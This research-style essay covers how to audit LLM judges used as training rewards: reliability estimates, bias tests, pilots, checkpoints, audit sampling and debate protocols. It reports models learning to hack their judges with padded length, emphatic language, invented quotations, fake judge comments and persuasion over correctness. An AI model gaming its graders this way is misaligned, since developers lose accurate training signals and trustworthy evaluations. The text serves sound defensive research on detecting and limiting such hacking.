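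Reliability is worth measuring only if it improves on predictions made from simpler measures. The main ones are plain accuracy, the tail statistic for the judge's top-scoring answers, and sensitivity to length or emphasis, which is how much a score changes when an argument is padded or put in capitals. Length sensitivity is a strong candidate. *Judging the Judges*, a third paper with that main title, trained a model to answer medical questions against different judges that all used the same rubric. The share of responses that hit a cap of 4,000 characters rose from 4% before training to between 16% and 97%, depending on the judge.

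The last step is to predict the onset for judges that were not used to fit the formula, and to record those predictions before training begins. These judges should come from model families that were also left out of the fitting, because size alone predicts little across families. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* reports final fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 for three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different family. The predictions should also beat a baseline that assigns the average onset to every judge.

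### Why an early measurement expires

Training can lower a judge's measured reliability just by making the model's answers more alike. In the earlier invented example of one judge called eight times, the variance between debates was 0.40 and the error variance was 0.26, for a reliability of 0.60. If the variance between debates falls to 0.10, reliability drops to 0.10/0.36, or 0.28, though the judge's errors are as large as before. Error then makes up a larger share of the training signal, but the drop isn't evidence of hacking.

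Training also produces arguments that the original sample did not contain. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models of three sizes against frozen judges on school mathematics. One round of training sharply raised the judges' false acceptance rates.

| Size of judge | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 65% | 89% |
| 8 billion | 44% | 93% |
| 14 billion | 60% | 89% |

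The judge that was strictest at first became the most lenient, so a developer who chose it for its low starting rate would have gained nothing. The final rates are close together and come from 128 problems, so their order could be due to chance.

A judge can become less accurate even if nobody optimizes against it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on older models' answers to mathematics problems. The judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Judges trained on the newer answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them. Training a model against a judge rewards answers that the judge overrates, so a measurement of the judge's reliability could go out of date faster during such training.

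### An audit before and during training

No known reliability threshold guarantees that a given amount of training is safe. A developer can still use these measurements to reject bad judges and to decide when to stop training. A reasonable audit would go as follows.

1. Run a pilot with the model that will be trained. It should argue for several different answers to each question, with repeated debates for each answer, and several judges should score every debate at least twice. The pilot must not be too small. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's prompt until it agreed with people on 80% of 15 code repositories. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. Even without any adjusting, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 52% to 96%.

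2. Estimate the variance components within questions, along with each judge's own specific error. Yang and colleagues also treat record-keeping as part of reliability. The developer should log which replies were unreadable and what verdict the program filled in, or a default verdict may pass for a consistent judge.

3. Estimate severity and test for known biases. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, provide a free tool from the research organization RAND that rewrites answers to be longer, shorter, paraphrased or laid out differently. It also reverses whether an answer meets the standard, to check that the verdict changes when it should. For debates, the developer would have to add emphatic language, invented quotations and comments that pretend to come from the judge.

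4. Check the judge against ground truth, with extra labels for the debates it scores highest. If people check 60 of these and find no wrong answers, the true error rate among them is probably below 5%. Where there is no answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful judge that takes no part in training. Such a judge can share the training judge's blind spots, as the refusals that cited invented policies showed, so people still need to read some of the outputs.

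5. Try best-of-n before training. If true accuracy falls as n rises, the judge is already unsafe to optimize against. Arcadia Alignment regard success in such a trial as necessary but not sufficient for training to work. Their full search took over 52,000 calls to the debaters per question, but leaving out the rebuttals would cut this to 2,550.

6. Set a cap on n or on training steps. For training, the best available basis is earlier runs with smaller models. Deng and colleagues predict a range of onsets for each training plan and evaluate the 20th percentile as a cautious limit. They also used their simulator to reorder the training problems, which nearly doubled the time before hacking took over. The method still needs testing on AI judges.

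7. Measure again at checkpoints. The developer should rescore some of the original debates, which reveals whether the provider has changed the judge, and label a fresh sample, which reveals whether the model has learned to fool it. If verdicts on the fresh sample worsen beyond a limit set in advance, training stops.

The third step needs a comparison with how judges score identical copies. When Dev and colleagues gave four judges identical copies of student essays, the scores matched the expected ones only 37.5% of the time on average. The match rate was higher in two of the three tests that changed only the layout, so the low rates in those tests are not evidence that layout matters. On responses to harmful requests, judges matched the expected verdict for 68% of identical copies but only 50% to 62% of copies with a new layout, which suggests that layout had an effect. Both results are based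 on about ten texts per test.

Checkpoints can also help forecast when sustained hacking will start. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away when the index was at 0.15, about 40 steps away at 0.35, and about 20 at 0.55. A developer with such a signal could check more often as it rises.

In debate training, Kenton and colleagues also had proposers from one checkpoint face critics from slightly earlier and later checkpoints. This shows whether either side is still getting better at winning, without requiring an answer key. But it can't show whether a proposer wins more often because it is right or because it has learned to persuade.

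Developers can use labels for training as well as monitoring. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a strong verifier checks a limited sample of the outputs that a weaker check has passed. In one setting, a pass earns 1.2 points. If the verifier checks 28% of passes and gives every hack it catches −5.94 points, a hack earns 0.72 × 1.2 − 0.28 × 5.94, or about −0.8 points on average. This removes the incentive to hack, even though the verifier doesn't check most hacks. The calculation assumes that the verifier is reliable, but the model could learn to fool it too.

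### Measuring judges or changing protocols

Kenton and colleagues would work on improving the protocol rather than the judge, because they suspect that strong optimization eventually defeats any fixed judge. If so, a better judge only postpones the failure. They think that instead of grading outputs, people should design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

Their own experiments support part of this argument. Every model they trained against a single judge learned to hack it, even when they averaged eight votes. Adding a critic kept the same judge useful for longer.

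How developers combine judges can also matter more than how many they use. In the medical experiments in *Judging the Judges*, training on the average of two judges' scores produced a model that scored 0.307 on a health benchmark, between the scores of the models trained on each judge alone. When training ignored the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most, the score was 0.347, slightly above the 0.339 for the best single judge. This method can help with errors specific to one judge, but it misses errors the judges share because they don't disagree about them. Another AI judge did the final scoring, so part of the gain could also come from a preference it shares with the training judges.

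However, changes to the protocol can make results worse. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions side by side, the model hacked the judge faster than when they showed it one. Asking for numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak. A developer has to measure how a protocol affects the verdicts to know whether it is good. Debate also still ends with a fixed judge that the critic can learn to sway.

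Timing matters even if every fixed judge fails eventually. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the typical step at which the fooled fraction reached 0.5 ranged from 19 to 192, depending on the judge and the model. A developer who needs 100 steps of training could finish safely with some of these combinations but not with others. A developer who plans to retrain or replace the judge before it fails also needs to know roughly how long it will last.

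Running the proposed experiment with and without a critic could address this dispute. If adding a critic delays the onset of judge hacking by more than switching from the worst judge to the best, the protocol deserves most of the effort. If the judges rank the same in both conditions, a developer could choose a judge using quick single-answer tests and then add the critic. But if the critic changes the ranking, because some judges check its claims and others accept them unchecked, a judge's reliability on single answers would be a poor guide to how well it will resist hacking in a debate.
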